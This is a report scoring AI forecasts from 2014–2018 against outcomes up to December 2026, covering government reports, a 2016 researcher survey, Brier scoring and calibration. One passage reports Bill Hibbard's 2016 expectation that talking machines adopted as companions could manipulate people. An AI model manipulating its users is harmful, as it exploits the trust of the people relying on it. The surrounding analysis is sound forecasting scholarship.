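# How well the AI forecasts of 2014–2018 held up

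## Who made AI forecasts between 2014 and 2018, and how can they be scored?

An AI forecast is a statement about what artificial intelligence will be able to do by some future time, how widely people will use it, or how its use will affect society. People have made such forecasts since the field began in the 1950s, and many of the early ones were far too optimistic. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, predicted in 1957 that computers would outplay humans at chess within a decade, but it took forty years. Between 2014 and 2018, governments, AI researchers, economists and company leaders made a new set of forecasts, many of them for about ten years ahead. Most of those ten-year periods have now passed, so we can compare the forecasts with what happened.

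### AI in 2016

These forecasts followed a run of successes in deep learning, a method in which large, layered networks of simple units, loosely inspired by the brain, learn to recognise patterns from examples. The most prominent success was in image recognition. On a popular test of labelling photographs, the best program's error rate fell from 26% in 2011 to 3.5% in 2015, compared with about 5% for people. *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), a White House report by the National Science and Technology Council, gives these figures and adds that the pace had surprised AI experts. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by the London company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest players of the board game Go, by four games to one.

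Each of these programs did one thing. The Council described the AI of the day as a set of separate problems, each needing its own methods, and judged it infeasible to turn a solution to one of them into a general one. Its staff asked researchers what progress towards general AI (AI at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks) would look like, and the technical challenge they raised most often was transfer learning. The hope was that a model trained to translate English into Spanish might then learn to translate Chinese into French, or to write Russian poetry, much more quickly than from scratch.

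In 2016 nobody had a general-purpose language model, a single program that can translate, write essays, answer questions and produce code on request. The roboticist Rodney Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, puts the arrival of today's large language models about a decade after deep learning's 2012 breakthrough. Forecasters therefore had to make separate guesses about translation, essay-writing and programming, with little reason to expect that one kind of system would advance all three.

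### The forecasters

Government forecasts appeared mainly in policy reports. The best known are the White House's 2016 reports on AI, which drew on workshops and public comments and were meant to state the expert consensus.

Some forecasts came from surveys of AI researchers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports the largest survey of the period. It was sent in 2016 to everyone who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 of the 1,634 researchers contacted answered.

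Economists and others who study work asked which jobs machines could take over. The most famous estimate, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University, put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Gruetzemacher, Dorner and colleagues, 2020) treats such studies as a branch of AI forecasting, alongside expert surveys and trend extrapolation.

Company and political leaders mostly forecast in speeches and interviews, often without numbers. A few individuals wrote lists of dated predictions and invited readers to check them. On 1 January 2018 Brooks published such a list, covering the years to 2050, partly because he was irritated by physicists, entrepreneurs and academics who made wild predictions about AI and bore no responsibility for being wrong. He dated his predictions "no earlier than" a given year, "by" a given year, or "not in my lifetime",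 which he defined as after 1 January 2050.

### What makes a forecast scorable

To be scored, a forecast needs a date, a probability and a clear test of whether the event happened. Lehner, Michelson and colleagues (2012), in *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts*, note that research on accuracy is effectively limited to forecasts with a well-defined event and a numerical probability. Recent forecasting tests also specify in advance what will settle each question. Wang, Wang and Deng (2026), in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows*, give every yes-or-no question a rule and a source for settling it. One of their questions, posed as of 1 July 2026, is whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The Office for National Statistics release of 13 August settles it.

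Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old forecasts made ten or more years ahead and found that many were too vague to judge. For example, a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988 is hard to check because nobody defined "reliable". A 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is easy to check because it gives a specific level and date.

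The AI forecasts of 2014–2018 tend to lack at least one of the three things needed to score them, which are a date, a probability and a clearly defined event. The letter at the front of the Council's report calls it "very unlikely" that machines will match humans' broad intelligence within 20 years, which sets a date of 2036 but gives no numerical probability and defines the event loosely. Frey and Osborne assigned probabilities to occupations but gave no firm year. The 2016 survey has both years and probabilities, but it asked when tasks would become "feasible", which is a weak test. Brooks chose his dates and wording carefully but gave no probabilities, so a reader cannot tell how confident he was in each prediction.

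Another weakness of Brooks's "no earlier than" dates is that only an early arrival can refute them, so they can hold up even if his picture of the future was mistaken. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, a review from the middle of 2026, he says he now thinks his predictions about people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong" in the 2030s because of how he framed them.

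Even precise terms can change meaning over a decade. In 2018 Brooks used "flying car" to mean a vehicle that drives on roads and also flies. By 2026, as he notes, people were using the term for electric multi-rotor aircraft with no wheels. Scoring his prediction therefore requires using his 2018 definition.

Forecasters in 2016 knew that the record of past forecasts was poor. The Council cited a review of fifty years of technology forecasts, which found that those looking more than ten years ahead were rarely better than coin flips. That comparison is shaky because it depends on the odds of guessing right, which usually can't be worked out for an open-ended statement about the year 2000. Muehlhauser did not find the review's chance baseline convincing.

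### Feasibility, deployment and effect

Two people can disagree about whether a forecast came true because they are checking different things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, separates technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. For a robot that folds laundry, the capability exists when a laboratory can build one that works, and deployment means that hotels and households use it in large numbers. The effect on society is the change for laundry workers, prices and the way people spend their evenings, and it may be small even when deployment is wide.

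The gap between feasibility and deployment can be long even where no technical obstacle remains. Brooks's 2018 example is the internet's address system. Engineers had defined a new version by 1996 because the old one was going to run out of addresses, but at the end of 2017 the new version still carried only between 2% and a little over 20% of traffic, depending on the category. Brooks has since given rough estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, that software typically takes twenty or more to reach mass use, and that a technology takes over fifty years of use at scale to reshape the economy. He chose the cases behind those numbers himself, and AI software may not follow them, but the distinction between feasibility and deployment is useful either way.

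Respondents to the 2016 survey forecast when tasks would be feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced labs could carry them out in less than a year if it chose to. They were to ignore whether any lab would choose to. This keeps commercial fashion out of the forecasts but makes them harder to check, because a task that no lab has done may be feasible but untried. Levermore (2023), who graded the survey's tasks for the research group Rethink Priorities, allowed labs an extra year after each forecast date and then counted only what they had publicly achieved. He thought this probably undercounted feasible tasks, and he called his judgements somewhat subjective.

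Frey and Osborne's 47% also belongs under feasibility. It is an estimate of automation risk, meaning the likelihood that machines could technically do an occupation's work. It does not measure whether employers would install the machines or whether employment would then fall.

### Median dates and calibration

Surveys usually report a median date, the year by which the middle respondent gives an event a 50% chance of happening. If five people answer 2020, 2022, 2026, 2035 and 2060, the median date is 2026, and it would still be 2026 if the last person had answered 2200.

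It is easy to misread a median date as a prediction that the event will happen in that year. It expresses an even chance. Over a large number of events, a group with sound judgement should see about half arrive by their median dates and about half arrive later. So one milestone that misses its median date is hardly evidence of error, while twenty out of twenty would be. (Even then the twenty may not be independent. If one breakthrough delivers ten milestones together, they are closer to one test than to ten.)

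Median dates also depend on how the question is worded. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents for the years by which an event would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening, and asked others for the chance that it would happen within fixed numbers of years. The two groups' answers were inconsistent, although both questions concern the same probability curve. Levermore gives the example of AI writing a top-forty song. The median respondent asked when the chance would reach 50% said ten years, but the median respondent asked for the chance within ten years said 27.5%.

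Grace and colleagues calculated their headline dates by fitting a smooth curve to each person's answers, averaging the curves across people and both ways of asking, and finding where the average crossed 50%. The result is not strictly the median answer. For a high-school essay, the headline date is 2026, but the median from the first way of asking is seven years after the survey, or 2023. Someone checking the forecast in 2024 could have judged it late or still open, depending on which date they used.

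Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the predicted events happen. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) describes testing it by collecting all the events to which a forecaster gave a probability close to some number, then checking whether the share that happened is close to that number. Brier's *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) reports such a check on 85 forecasts of rain. When the forecasters put the chance at 80% or more, it rained only half the time. They could tell wetter periods from drier ones, but they were overconfident.

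A forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help anyone predict the tosses. A useful score must reward forecasters for giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, as well as for calibration.

### The Brier score

Glenn Brier, who worked at the US Weather Bureau, wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to shade their real opinions. In its modern form for yes-or-no questions it is

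$$BS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

where $N$ is the number of forecasts, $p_i$ is the probability given to event $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. Zero is perfect, and 1 means complete certainty in the wrong answer every time. (Brier's original version counts the "yes" and the "no" separately and so runs from 0 to 2. Scores from his paper need halving before anyone compares them with modern ones.)

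Suppose that in 2016 someone made three forecasts for 2026. All three are invented.

| Forecast | Probability | Happened? | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program passes a certain medical exam | 0.9 | Yes (1) | (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 |
| A shirt-ironing robot goes on sale | 0.6 | No (0) | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
| Half of a country's trains run without drivers | 0.2 | No (0) | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a Brier score of about 0.14. Answering 50% to every question would have scored 0.25. A bolder forecaster might have leaned the same way on each question but given 100%, 100% and 0%. Two of the gaps would then be 0 and the third would be 1, for a score of about 0.33, which is worse than answering 50% throughout. Both forecasters leaned the right way on two of the three questions, but the bolder one scored worse because they were certain about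 the question they both got wrong.

Honesty is the best policy under this rule, and a line of algebra shows why. If a forecaster believes the chance is $q$ but announces $p$, the score to expect is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = (p-q)^2 + q(1-q)$$

The second term does not depend on what the forecaster announces, and the first is smallest when $p = q$. A forecaster who believes an event has a 70% chance of happening and says so expects a score of 0.21. Announcing 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30.

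The same formula explains why Brier scores on different sets of questions are not comparable. The term $q(1-q)$ is the expected score of a forecaster who gives exactly the right probability, and it depends on the questions. It is about 0.01 for events with a 1% chance and 0.25 for events with an even chance. Someone who forecasts only long shots can therefore score well without much skill. A fair comparison needs forecasters who answered the same questions, or at least a simple baseline on those questions. Wang and colleagues stress that a good Brier score also does not prove good calibration, because a forecaster who separates the yes cases from the no cases well can score well and still be overconfident.

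### The rules for scoring

This report uses outcomes as of early December 2026. A forecast whose date hasn't passed stays open, however strong the trend looks, unless the event has already happened. This rule is stricter than that of Brooks, who in his 2026 review marked several of his predictions correct before their dates. One was that no robot able to help elderly people with several physical tasks would be in use before 2028. He may well be right, but that prediction is still open here.

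We judge vague statements by their plain meaning and label them as vague. Muehlhauser allows that an imprecise forecast can still be clearly true or false when every reasonable reading leads to the same verdict. When the readings disagree, we give a verdict for each. We don't give Brier scores to forecasts that use words such as "likely" instead of numerical probabilities. Lehner and colleagues proposed inferring probabilities from the wording of such forecasts, but Muehlhauser wanted to see the method tested more widely before relying on it. We also have only a handful of vague statements from each source, so the inferred probabilities would determine the result.

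Most forecasts of general AI are still unresolved under these rules. Sarma and colleagues call the lack of resolved forecasts a basic gap in the field, because nobody can check forecasters' calibration without them. The nearest substitute is the set of shorter-range milestones in the 2016 survey, which Grace and colleagues hoped would provide evidence of how reliable individual experts are. It is uncertain whether skill at forecasting ten years ahead carries over to forty. Levermore looked for evidence on whether good short-term forecasters are also good long-term ones and found none either way.

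## What did government reports say AI would be able to do, and were they right?

The fullest official forecast of the period is the White House report of October 2016. In it, the National Science and Technology Council expected machines to match or beat people at more and more separate tasks, but agreed with the consensus of private-sector experts that general AI was at least decades away. The council wrote that a "broad chasm" seemed to lie between narrow and general AI, and that decades of attempts to reach general AI by extending narrow methods had made little headway. The covering letter described human-level machines as very unlikely within 20 years.

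Only the forecast about separate tasks can be judged now, and it was right. *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026), a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, includes a chart of results up to 2025 that shows AI above the human level on several standard tests. But the forecast was a safe one, because machines had been passing people at one task after another since chess in 1997, and the Council gave no number or date.

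The forecasts about general AI remain open until 2036, but they had less support than their wording suggests. A footnote to the "decades" claim gives the range of expert opinion as 2030 to centuries away, and 2030 was then 14 years off. Later in the report, the Council cites a survey in which half the AI researchers gave human-level AI at least an even chance by 2040. That view is hard to reconcile with calling it very unlikely by 2036. Two months later, the White House published a follow-up on jobs, the Executive Office of the President's *Artificial Intelligence, Automation, and the Economy* (2016). Its covering letter repeats the 20-year sentence almost word for word but changes "very unlikely" to "unlikely". Two officials signed both letters, and the second letter doesn't explain the change.

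### The argument for a chasm

The Council expected a long wait mainly because each narrow problem seemed to need its own methods, as it explained in footnote 12. This was a fair description of AI in 2016. AlphaGo combined networks trained on Go positions with a search through possible moves, and nothing in that design would have helped its builders translate a sentence. In another footnote, the Council warned that it was "tempting but incorrect" to see a machine solve one task and imagine machines with a much broader range of abilities.

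The weak point in the Council's argument is the "apparent need to develop specific methods". That need came from the methods of the day, and the Council had no strong reason to think it came from the problems themselves. The White House's December report on the economy made the same assumption. It described AI as "not a single technology, but rather a collection of technologies", and therefore concluded that its effects would spread unevenly through the economy.

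The Council asked researchers how the government would know if general AI was getting closer. Some would look for machines that could handle broader, less structured tasks, such as a robot that could do all routine housecleaning as well as a person. Others would look for a single method that could do work that had previously needed several. A third group named particular technical problems, most often transfer learning.

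### One method for many tasks

Large language models turned out to be the single method. Engineers train such a model on one task, which is to predict the next piece of a text (a token, roughly a word or part of a word) from everything that comes before it. They adjust the model's parameters $\theta$ to make this sum as small as possible:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

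Here $x_t$ is the token that came next and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model gave it. The sum would be zero if the model had given each of these tokens a probability of 1.

The training text includes bilingual web pages, worked exam answers and computer code. A model that can translate will predict the second half of a bilingual page better than one that can't, and a model that can program will predict the next line of code better. So training on this one task rewards many skills, including translation and programming, though neither appears in the formula.

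Getting from there to a general-purpose tool took several steps. In 2017 researchers at Google published the transformer, a network design that handles long sequences well and trains efficiently on large amounts of text. In 2020 OpenAI released GPT-3, a transformer trained on a large part of the public internet. Users could describe a task such as translation, arithmetic or question-answering, or show a few examples of it, and GPT-3 would attempt it without any change to its parameters. Developers then trained such models further on answers that people had written or rated, which made them much better at following instructions, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022. Developers have since turned images, sounds and on-screen actions into tokens as well, so the same method covers them.

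This milestone arrived in about 2020 by the Council's wording, which calls for one method that covers a larger domain of applications than before. The researchers had imagined unifying different "styles" of AI, and the Council's report lists five rival schools, including those who reason with logical symbols and those who build brain-inspired networks. Instead, the networks largely replaced the other styles, which remain mostly as tools that a language model can call on, such as search engines and proof checkers.

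Researchers had also reminded the Council that major advances in computing took 15 years or more to get from the laboratory to industrial maturity. Counting from the transformer, language models reached the mass market in about five. (Counting from the first neural networks, they took more than half a century, so the rule survives if one is free to choose the starting point.)

### Transfer learning

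The Council's example of transfer was a translation model that quickly learns a new pair of languages, or poetry. Google's engineers came close to the first part within weeks. In November 2016 they described a system trained to translate between Japanese and English and between Korean and English, which could also translate between Japanese and Korean without any training examples for that pair. The system could only translate, not write poetry.

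Language models can do more than the example requires. A current chatbot can translate Chinese into French and write a Russian poem in the same conversation, without extra training.

The chatbot had already read a great deal of Chinese, French and Russian, which makes its achievement less like a person learning a new skill, and a sceptic could object that it isn't transfer. There is better evidence from 2022, when OpenAI's researchers described training a model to follow instructions with examples that were almost all in English. The model often followed instructions in other languages too. It had applied a skill learned in one setting to another, which is what the Council meant by transfer.

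So two of the three signs had appeared within about six years. They may have been poor signs. According to a summary by the website Trendflows, the 2026 AI Index reports that models which solve olympiad-level mathematics read analogue clocks correctly only 50.1% of the time. A system can evidently transfer skills between languages and still lack abilities that most schoolchildren have. Even so, the Council's main argument for a chasm no longer holds. The argument was that narrow solutions had failed to generalise, but training on one narrow task, predicting text, has since produced something general. The 20-year forecast could still come true, but defending it would now take a different argument.

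### The housecleaning robot

Shops have sold robot vacuum cleaners since the early 2000s, but nobody yet sells a robot that can also change the beds, scrub the bath and tidy a child's bedroom as well as a person would. Robots complete only 12% of household tasks, according to an AI Index figure cited by Trendflows. That figure dates from the spring of 2026, and robotics is moving quickly, but later sources do not describe a breakthrough. *What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 18 November 2026) imagines a care home in 2036 where humanoids make beds, collect laundry and fetch water. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus had predicted in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* that home humanoids would be "all demo and very little product".

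AI has become much better at broad, loosely defined tasks on computers. OSWorld tests whether an AI system can get things done with ordinary computer programs. Stanford HAI reports that the best score rose from about 5% in 2024 to 66.3% in 2025, compared with 72.35% for people. The researchers who told the Council to watch for "less structured" tasks were therefore right about computer work, but the example they gave was a kind of task where progress has been slower.

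It was also an odd example for its purpose, because the Council defined general AI by cognitive tasks. A cleaning robot must also handle objects well, move safely around children and pets, and be affordable for households, so a machine could meet the Council's definition years before anyone built a robot that could clean a bathroom.

### Hibbard's objection

The Council wrote that many people compared the promise of AI to the effects of mobile computing. Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, replied in *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016) that the right comparison was the first appearance of life on Earth and the evolution of the human brain. He suspected that the officials knew this and chose the milder comparison to avoid alarming the public, but he offered no evidence for that.

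Hibbard argued that minds have a physical basis, so technology will eventually produce brains as good as ours and then better ones. This argument includes no date, so the Council could have accepted all of it and still written "very unlikely" within 20 years. Hibbard's more concrete expectations are more useful here. He wrote that the richest technology companies were working hard on machines that could converse as well as people do. He also wrote that people would adopt talking machines as constant companions, and that the machines could then manipulate them. He expected AI to leave many people unemployed in the near term.

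Hibbard was right to pick out conversation. The Council's own examples of narrow AI were strategy games, translation, self-driving vehicles and image recognition, and its milestones did not include a machine that anyone could talk to about anything. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, was happier with the report than Hibbard was. Its *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) called the result "very promising" because the Council took long-term risks seriously enough to recommend research on them.

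### Watching for milestones

The Council recommended that its subcommittee on machine learning and AI follow the milestones, revise the list as expert opinion changed, report regularly to senior officials, and consider reporting to the public. In two further recommendations, the Council asked the government to watch for milestones in other countries and companies to tell the government when they expected to reach one soon.

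The administration left office three months later. The subcommittee does not appear to have published a running list of milestones after that, although AI had reached two large ones by 2022. Companies' reports remained voluntary until October 2023, when President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to tell the government about their training runs. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

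The best-known public record of AI progress has come from a university. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) describes the Index as an independent project that grew out of Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI. Its steering committee in 2021 included Terah Lyons, who had been an officer of the White House subcommittee in 2016. So some of the same people did the monitoring, but outside the government and with no power to make companies answer. The Council had warned that monitoring would get harder if competition made the companies more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) describes AI's capabilities as advancing quickly and the ability to measure and manage them as advancing more slowly.

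### Stanford's picture of 2030

The One Hundred Year Study also produced a forecast that the White House used as a source. *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016) described how AI might change a typical North American city over the next fifteen years. The panel organised its work around eight areas of life in which AI was already starting to have an effect: transport, home robots, healthcare, education, poor communities, public safety, employment and entertainment (Grosz and Stone, 2018, *A Century Long Commitment to Assessing Artificial Intelligence*).

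The clearest capability forecast is about home robots. The panel expected them to become safer and more useful, but thought that technical limits and the cost of reliable machinery would keep them to narrow jobs such as delivering packages and cleaning offices. The forecast runs to 2030 and has held so far. The panel included Brooks, who had co-founded the company behind the Roomba vacuum cleaner and knew how hard it was to sell a robot to a household.

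Stanford convenes a new panel every five years, and each one looks back at the last. The second panel, in 2021, still thought fully general AI was far off, but it singled out the kind of training behind language models as important progress. The third reported in November 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Stanford AI100 report*, quotes its chair, Michael Wooldridge of Oxford University, as saying that since 2021 powerful general-purpose tools have gone from "a point of speculation to an everyday reality". Smith (2026), in *AI100 longitudinal study examines how AI has entered the mainstream*, lists the panel's conclusions, two of which bear on the earlier forecasts: AI is already transforming the creative industries, mathematics and software development, which people had believed were beyond its reach, and few people predicted, even five years ago, where AI would be today.

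The eight areas in the 2016 report don't include mathematics or software development. The first panel was writing about city life, so it can't be faulted for leaving out mathematics. It started, though, with areas where AI was already in use and asked what would come next in each. That method works well for robot vacuum cleaners, but it can't identify uses that don't exist yet.

### The JASON report

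JASON is a group of scientists who advise the US government, mainly on defence. Its *Perspectives on Research in Artificial Intelligence and Artificial General Intelligence*, given to the Pentagon in January 2017, defined general AI by a human-like ability to pursue long-term goals rather than by breadth. JASON judged that weapon systems with some autonomy were "in no sense a step–not even a small step" towards machines that set their own goals (quoted in Federation of American Scientists, 2017).

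That correctly described the weapons of 2017 but made no forecast. JASON also thought AI would in all likelihood be integral to most future defence systems, and it warned that the difficulty of checking neural networks for safety and reliability was a "potential roadblock" to using them. It said the networks were so intricate that people had very little intuition for how they would fail.

Smith's list includes the Stanford panel's finding that military AI has gone from speculation to "a transformative force in active conflicts". So JASON was right about the direction, although nobody has shown that "most" defence systems now depend on AI. The roadblock did not stop armed forces from using AI. JASON seems to have assumed that they would, or at least might, wait for proof that it was reliable, which was a judgement more about institutions than technology.

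### China's targets

A target states what someone intends to bring about, which may differ from what they expect to happen, as a forecast would state. A government may set a target that it thinks it has only a modest chance of reaching, so it can miss the target through bad luck or too little money without having predicted anything wrongly. It may also meet a target because of the spending that came with it.

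China's State Council published its *New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* in July 2017. The plan called for the country's AI to match the world's advanced level by 2020 and for some of its AI technologies and applications to lead the world by 2025. By 2030, China was to be the world's main centre of AI innovation. The plan also set targets for the size of the core AI industry, 150 billion yuan by 2020 and 400 billion by 2025, but those measure business rather than capability.

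Nobody defined "in step", so the 2020 target is too vague to score. For 2025 there is at least a relevant measurement. On the website Arena, people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which, and their votes produce a rating for each model. Stanford HAI's figures for 2026 give the top American model 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464. On the usual scale for such ratings, a lead of 39 points means that the stronger model should win a share of

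$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-39/400}} \approx 0.56$$

of the votes between them. That is a small lead, and The Decoder (2026), a technology news site, reports the gap between the two countries as "practically closed". But American models have led throughout the period the chart covers. If "world-leading" means among the leaders, China met its target. If it means ahead of everyone else, these ratings don't show it, though they cover only chatbots and the plan asked for success in only some technologies.

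### The House of Lords and a forecasting workshop

In April 2018, the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence published *AI in the UK: ready, willing and able?* The report concluded that many hopes and fears about AI were out of line with reality, and that the real opportunities and risks were more mundane than superintelligence or a world without work. The committee gave no dates, so no single verdict on this conclusion is possible. Readers in 2019 would probably have agreed with it, but there is more reason to doubt it in 2026.

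Many forecasts in these documents were cautious, but participants in a 2017 US National Science Foundation workshop on computing with images, sound and text made much bolder ones. According to the *Report of 2017 NSF Workshop on Multimedia Challenges, Opportunities and Research Roadmaps* (2019), they expected that by about 2032 automatic systems would check the facts in news stories, AI would guide teaching more than human teachers did, with better results, and self-driving vehicles would work in almost all circumstances. None of these forecasts has been settled yet.

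They also expected automated assistants that hold conversations to be everywhere, and people to accept them. This is the closest these documents come to forecasting the chatbots of the 2020s, and it came true about a decade early. The Decoder reports that generative AI has reached 53% of the population, and that it did so faster than the personal computer or the internet.

### The verdicts

| Claim | Horizon | Outcome by December 2026 | Verdict |
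|---|---|---|---|
| Council: machines will beat people at more and more tasks | None | They have | Right, but vague and safe |
| Council: human-level machines very unlikely within 20 years | 2036 | Not yet due | Open |
| Council: general AI at least decades away | 2036 or later | Not yet due | Open |
| Council: a narrow solution can't be made general | None (describes 2016) | Language models generalise from one training task | True when written, out of date by about 2020 |
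| Warning sign: one method replaces several | None | Language models, from about 2020 | Reached |
| Warning sign: transfer learning | None | Language models, by about 2022 | Reached |
| Warning sign: broader, less structured tasks | None | Near human level on computers; robots complete 12% of household tasks | Partly reached; no housecleaning robot |
| Hibbard: machines will converse as well as people and become companions | None | Conversational AI is in everyday use | Right in direction, undated |
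| Stone and colleagues: home robots stay limited to narrow jobs | 2030 | True so far | Open |
| JASON: AI integral to most future defence systems | None | In use in active conflicts | Right in direction; "most" not shown |
| JASON: problems of validation may block military use | None | Armed forces use AI anyway | Did not happen |
| China: in step with the world's advanced level | 2020 (target) | No agreed test | Too vague |
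| China: some technologies world-leading | 2025 (target) | Slightly behind the US in chatbot ratings | Met if it means among the leaders; not shown if it means first |
| House of Lords: AI's real effects are mundane | None | Depends on the reading | Too vague |
| NSF workshop: people accept conversational assistants everywhere | About 2032 | Happened in the 2020s | Right, and early |
| NSF workshop: AI guides teaching more than teachers do | About 2032 | Not yet due | Open |

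## How well did AI researchers predict when machines would master specific tasks?

Government reports rarely predicted when machines would master a particular task, but the machine-learning researchers who answered the 2016 survey did so for 32 tasks, from folding laundry to proving new theorems. Most of the predicted dates have now passed. The researchers were roughly right about how many tasks machines would master within ten years, but poor at predicting which ones.

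### The survey questions

Grace and colleagues collected the answers between 3 May and 28 June 2016, so the ten-year forecasts ran until about June 2026. About a fifth of the people contacted replied, 352 in all, and most of them worked at universities. They had worked in the field for less time than a sample of those who didn't reply (8.6 years against 11.1) and had fewer citations. Grace and colleagues still ruled out a large bias from the traits they could measure.

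Each respondent saw four of the 32 milestones, chosen at random. Some answered in years and others in percentages. AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey, gives the median answers for both groups in a fuller account, *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016). The median dates below come from those who answered in years, because the 2023 graders used those dates. The ten-year chances come from those who answered in percentages.

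The forecasts are about feasibility, so a task counts if a leading lab "could implement it in less than a year", even if no lab wants to.

Respondents had little time to make these predictions. AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout* shows an estimated time of 12 minutes for the whole questionnaire, which also covered human-level AI, safety and the effects of hardware. Respondents were asked for their "current best guesses". Between 24 and 52 people considered each milestone, split between two versions of the question, so a median date can rest on about a dozen opinions.

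### Two gradings from 2023

Levermore judged in February 2023 that machines had mastered ten of the 32 tasks. They could win at poker, transcribe speech, group unfamiliar images, show a filmed scene from a new angle, sort long lists, write simple Python code, explain moves in games, and answer three kinds of factual question. By his estimate, the researchers had expected about nine. He gave their forecasts a Brier score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 from always saying 50%.

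He then scored altered versions of the forecasts. Putting every date 1.5 times further away gave a score of 0.27, putting every date 1.5 times closer gave 0.29, and shuffling the forecasts among the tasks gave 0.31. Levermore concluded that the researchers had judged the pace of progress fairly well and had some idea of which areas would advance fastest.

The evidence about areas is weaker than it looks, because the 0.31 came from a single random shuffle and the average over all possible shuffles is about 0.27. Someone who gave every task the same 28% chance (nine out of 32) would have scored 0.22, almost as good as the researchers' score. So by 2023, the researchers' knowledge of individual tasks had hardly improved their score.

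In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Scott Alexander compared the median dates with the years in which AI first managed each task. He counted six tasks as early and six as late, which is about what an unbiased group should produce. Read strictly, his table has eight late tasks, but three of those missed by a year or less. Only one task, the video game Angry Birds, had passed its 90% date without AI managing it. Alexander was amazed by the forecasts until he looked at the 2022 repeat of the survey. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025) that later respondents had moved 15 of 18 dates further away compared with 2016.

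### The essay and other disputes

The forecast for the school essay impressed Alexander most. Its median date was 2023, and he judged that AI had managed the task that year. Levermore marked the same task as not met.

The wording called for a history essay that would "receive high grades and pass plagiarism detectors". Levermore found a teacher who gave two ChatGPT history essays 9 out of 20 or lower, and a university essay that barely passed with 53. He reasoned that if ChatGPT could earn top marks, somebody would have said so publicly. A reader commenting on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the online copy of Levermore's article, pointed him to a better essay from Microsoft's Bing chatbot. He agreed that it was good enough, but the chatbot had come out after his cut-off, so he still counted the task as not achieved. He calculated that counting the essay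 would have worsened the researchers' score to 0.24.

It seems odd that such a well-timed forecast should damage the score. The cause is Levermore's rounding. He graded the forecasts at 5.5 years after the survey, but respondents had given only three points each, and when 5.5 years fell between two points he used the lower probability. For the essay they had said 10% at two years and 50% at seven, so he credited them with 10%. A straight line between those points gives

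$$0.10 + 0.40 \times \frac{5.5-2}{7-2} = 0.38$$

If the essay counts as met, a forecast of 10% costs 0.81 and a forecast of 38% costs only 0.38.

The rounding, which Levermore thought was unfair to the researchers, makes little difference over the whole list because it also hid some of their overconfidence. With straight-line probabilities instead, their chance for Angry Birds, for example, rises from 50% to 80%. Using these probabilities for all 32 tasks and Levermore's own verdicts gives a score of 0.22, which doesn't change if the essay task is counted as achieved.

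Several other verdicts depended on how the grader read a phrase:

- In the StarCraft task, AI had to "beat the best human Starcraft 2 players at least 50% of the time", and it could see only "a video of the screen". DeepMind's AlphaStar beat 99.8% of human players in 2019, but not the very best, and it did not play from video. One reader replied that DeepMind had deliberately limited AlphaStar's speed and could probably have met the standard without that limit.
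- Translation had to match "a human who is fluent in both languages but unskilled at translation". Levermore asked three bilingual friends, who all thought they could beat AI on web pages. Alexander was inclined to count the task as met after quick tests of ChatGPT, but left it unmet in his published table.
- The sorting program had to learn its method "without being given the form of the solution". Levermore's example was a very fast sorting algorithm that uses machine learning. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts had doubted that language models counted here, but deferred to Levermore on this example.
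- The Python task supplied "only" a description of a sorted list and some examples. Stein-Perlman objected that language models had already seen such programs in training. Levermore took the word to cover what a user gives the system when setting the task.
- An explanation of a game had to be given "in a way that feels concise and complete to a layman". Levermore accepted this one after ChatGPT explained its own Scrabble moves.

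Levermore's first version (2023) had a score of 0.19. He then changed two verdicts, removing StarCraft from the list of successes and adding the explanations task. The StarCraft change didn't affect the score, because a 50% forecast adds a penalty of 0.25 whether or not the task is achieved. The explanations change raised it to 0.21.

### Mathematics after 2023

The Putnam is a six-hour mathematics contest for North American undergraduates, with twelve problems worth ten points each. The Mathematical Association of America's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition* (2026) reports that 4,335 students took the December 2025 contest, with a median score of 2 and a top score of 110.

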